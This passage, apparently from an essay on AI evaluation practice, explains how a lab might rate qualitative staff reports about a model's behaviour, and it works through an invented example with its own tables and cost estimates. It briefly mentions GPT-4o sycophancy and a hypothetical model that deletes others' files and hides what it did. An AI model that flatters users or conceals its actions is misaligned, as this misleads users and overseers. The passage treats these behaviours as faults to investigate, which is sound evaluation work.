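Health researchers have a more explicit way to judge qualitative evidence, called GRADE-CERQual (Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research). Reviewers who combine several interview studies use it to tell the writers of medical guidelines how far to trust each finding. They start by assuming high confidence and lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have concerns about any of four components.

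The imaginary lab can apply these components to its 30 staff reports to rate the finding "Employees often experience the new model as closing conversations before they are ready". The details in the table are invented.

| Component | What it asks | What the lab has | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Did the researchers collect and analyse the material soundly? | Employees chose what to report, and 20 of the 30 reports came after a popular post on the subject | Serious |
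| Coherence | Does the finding fit the material, including cases that point the other way? | 24 reports describe a goodbye or closing summary, and 6 describe the model trying to have the last word | Minor |
| Adequacy of data | Is there enough material, in enough detail? | 19 employees wrote the reports, and 12 reports include a full description and a transcript | Moderate |
| Relevance | Do the people and settings match those the finding is about? | The finding is about all employees, but most of those who reported were engineers | Moderate |

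Together, these concerns suggest low confidence, meaning the finding may well be true but could also misrepresent what employees experience. The rating is a judgement rather than a tally of the concerns, and another rater might choose moderate. Two people from outside the team that trained the model should therefore rate the finding separately and record their reasons before comparing them.

The lab can also use the table to see how to improve its evidence. More reports from the same engineers would barely strengthen any of the components. Interviews with ten writers and ten managers, chosen without regard to whether they had complained, would strengthen the first and the last. If they described the same experience without prompting, the lab could reasonably raise its confidence to moderate.

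The method was designed for findings that draw on several studies, but the lab has a single collection of reports. It also doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs, so the lab needs its random sample for that.

A finding may need investigating even when confidence in it is low. Testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off would have rated very low as evidence of sycophancy because it contained so little detail. OpenAI should still have spent a day finding out what the testers meant, given how many people used the model.

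### A paragraph for the card

Suppose the lab has now done all the work described so far, including a blinded comparison with its old model. It could print this in its system card, with the coding scheme in an appendix:

In 30 of 300 reports on this model, staff complained that it closed conversations before the user had finished. We found this in 30 of 300 sessions sampled at random from our 20,000 internal sessions (10%, 95% interval 7% to 14%). Two coders read the sample separately and agreed moderately well (kappa 0.72). In a blinded comparison on new conversations, this model did it in 60 of 500 and the previous model in 25 of 500. Most of the difference came from discussions and advice, a pattern we noticed only afterwards and have not retested. All the users were our employees, and rates may differ for other people. We do not know the cause.

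The paragraph is about as long as a typical anecdote in a system card, and it lets a reader recalculate the rates and see which claims are unresolved. It leaves out the CERQual rating because the lab no longer relies on the 30 reports to say how the model behaves. If the lab also says that employees found the endings cold or dismissive, it should give the rating for that statement.

Many remarks will never get this much attention, but the lab can report them honestly in a sentence or two: "Some employees said that the model ends conversations too early. We have not checked how often this happens or whether earlier models did the same." This is more useful than calling the complaints "scattered".

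### What the procedure costs

Published accounts rarely say how long such work takes, so these estimates for the imaginary lab are invented too.

| Work | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Filling in 300 report forms, at two minutes each | 10 hours |
| Writing the coding scheme and trying it out | 20 hours |
| Two coders reading 300 sampled sessions, at six minutes each | 60 hours |
| Settling disagreements | 5 hours |
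| One coder reading the 1,000 transcripts from the comparison, and another checking 200 | 120 hours |
| Total | 215 hours |

Five people could do this in a little over a week. The volunteers' 1,000 conversations are mostly work they would have done anyway, but the lab has to wait for them. If 200 employees contribute five each, collecting them might take another week or two.

Larger reviews take much longer. Lorica reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, which included interviews with about 15 employees. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access to the model for a narrower set of tests.

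The work need not delay a release if it starts early. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card six weeks after wide internal use began, which would have been enough time for the lab's whole procedure. A complaint that appears in the last week is harder to deal with, and so is a new snapshot that arrives after the coders have finished. In that case, the lab can keep the coding scheme and repeat only the parts needed to support the claims it wants to publish.

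How much delay is worthwhile depends partly on whether the developer can undo the release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but that didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has more reason to wait when testers have doubts they can't yet explain.

The most serious observations don't need the full procedure. If a model deletes other people's files or tries to hide what it has done, one authentic transcript is reason enough to act, and the developer can work out later how often it happens. Minor observations don't need it either. It takes a program minutes to count a verbal habit, such as OpenAI models mentioning goblins, and a joke that someone enjoyed only needs to be labelled as an anecdote.

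When testers have a vague doubt about a fault that could be serious, a quick check should come first. Each tester privately writes down what felt wrong and attaches a transcript. Colleagues then test the most worrying concrete behaviour on the old and new models. If the check finds nothing, the developer still has to decide whether the testers noticed something the check didn't measure.

The full procedure suits behaviour that is fairly common and depends on judgement, where a particular result would lead the developer to change its training or publish a comparison. Early winding down is fairly common and depends on judgement, but it would rarely justify holding back a release. The lab could code the random sample, release the model with the first two sentences of the paragraph in its card, and run the comparison later if it was considering training the model out of the habit.
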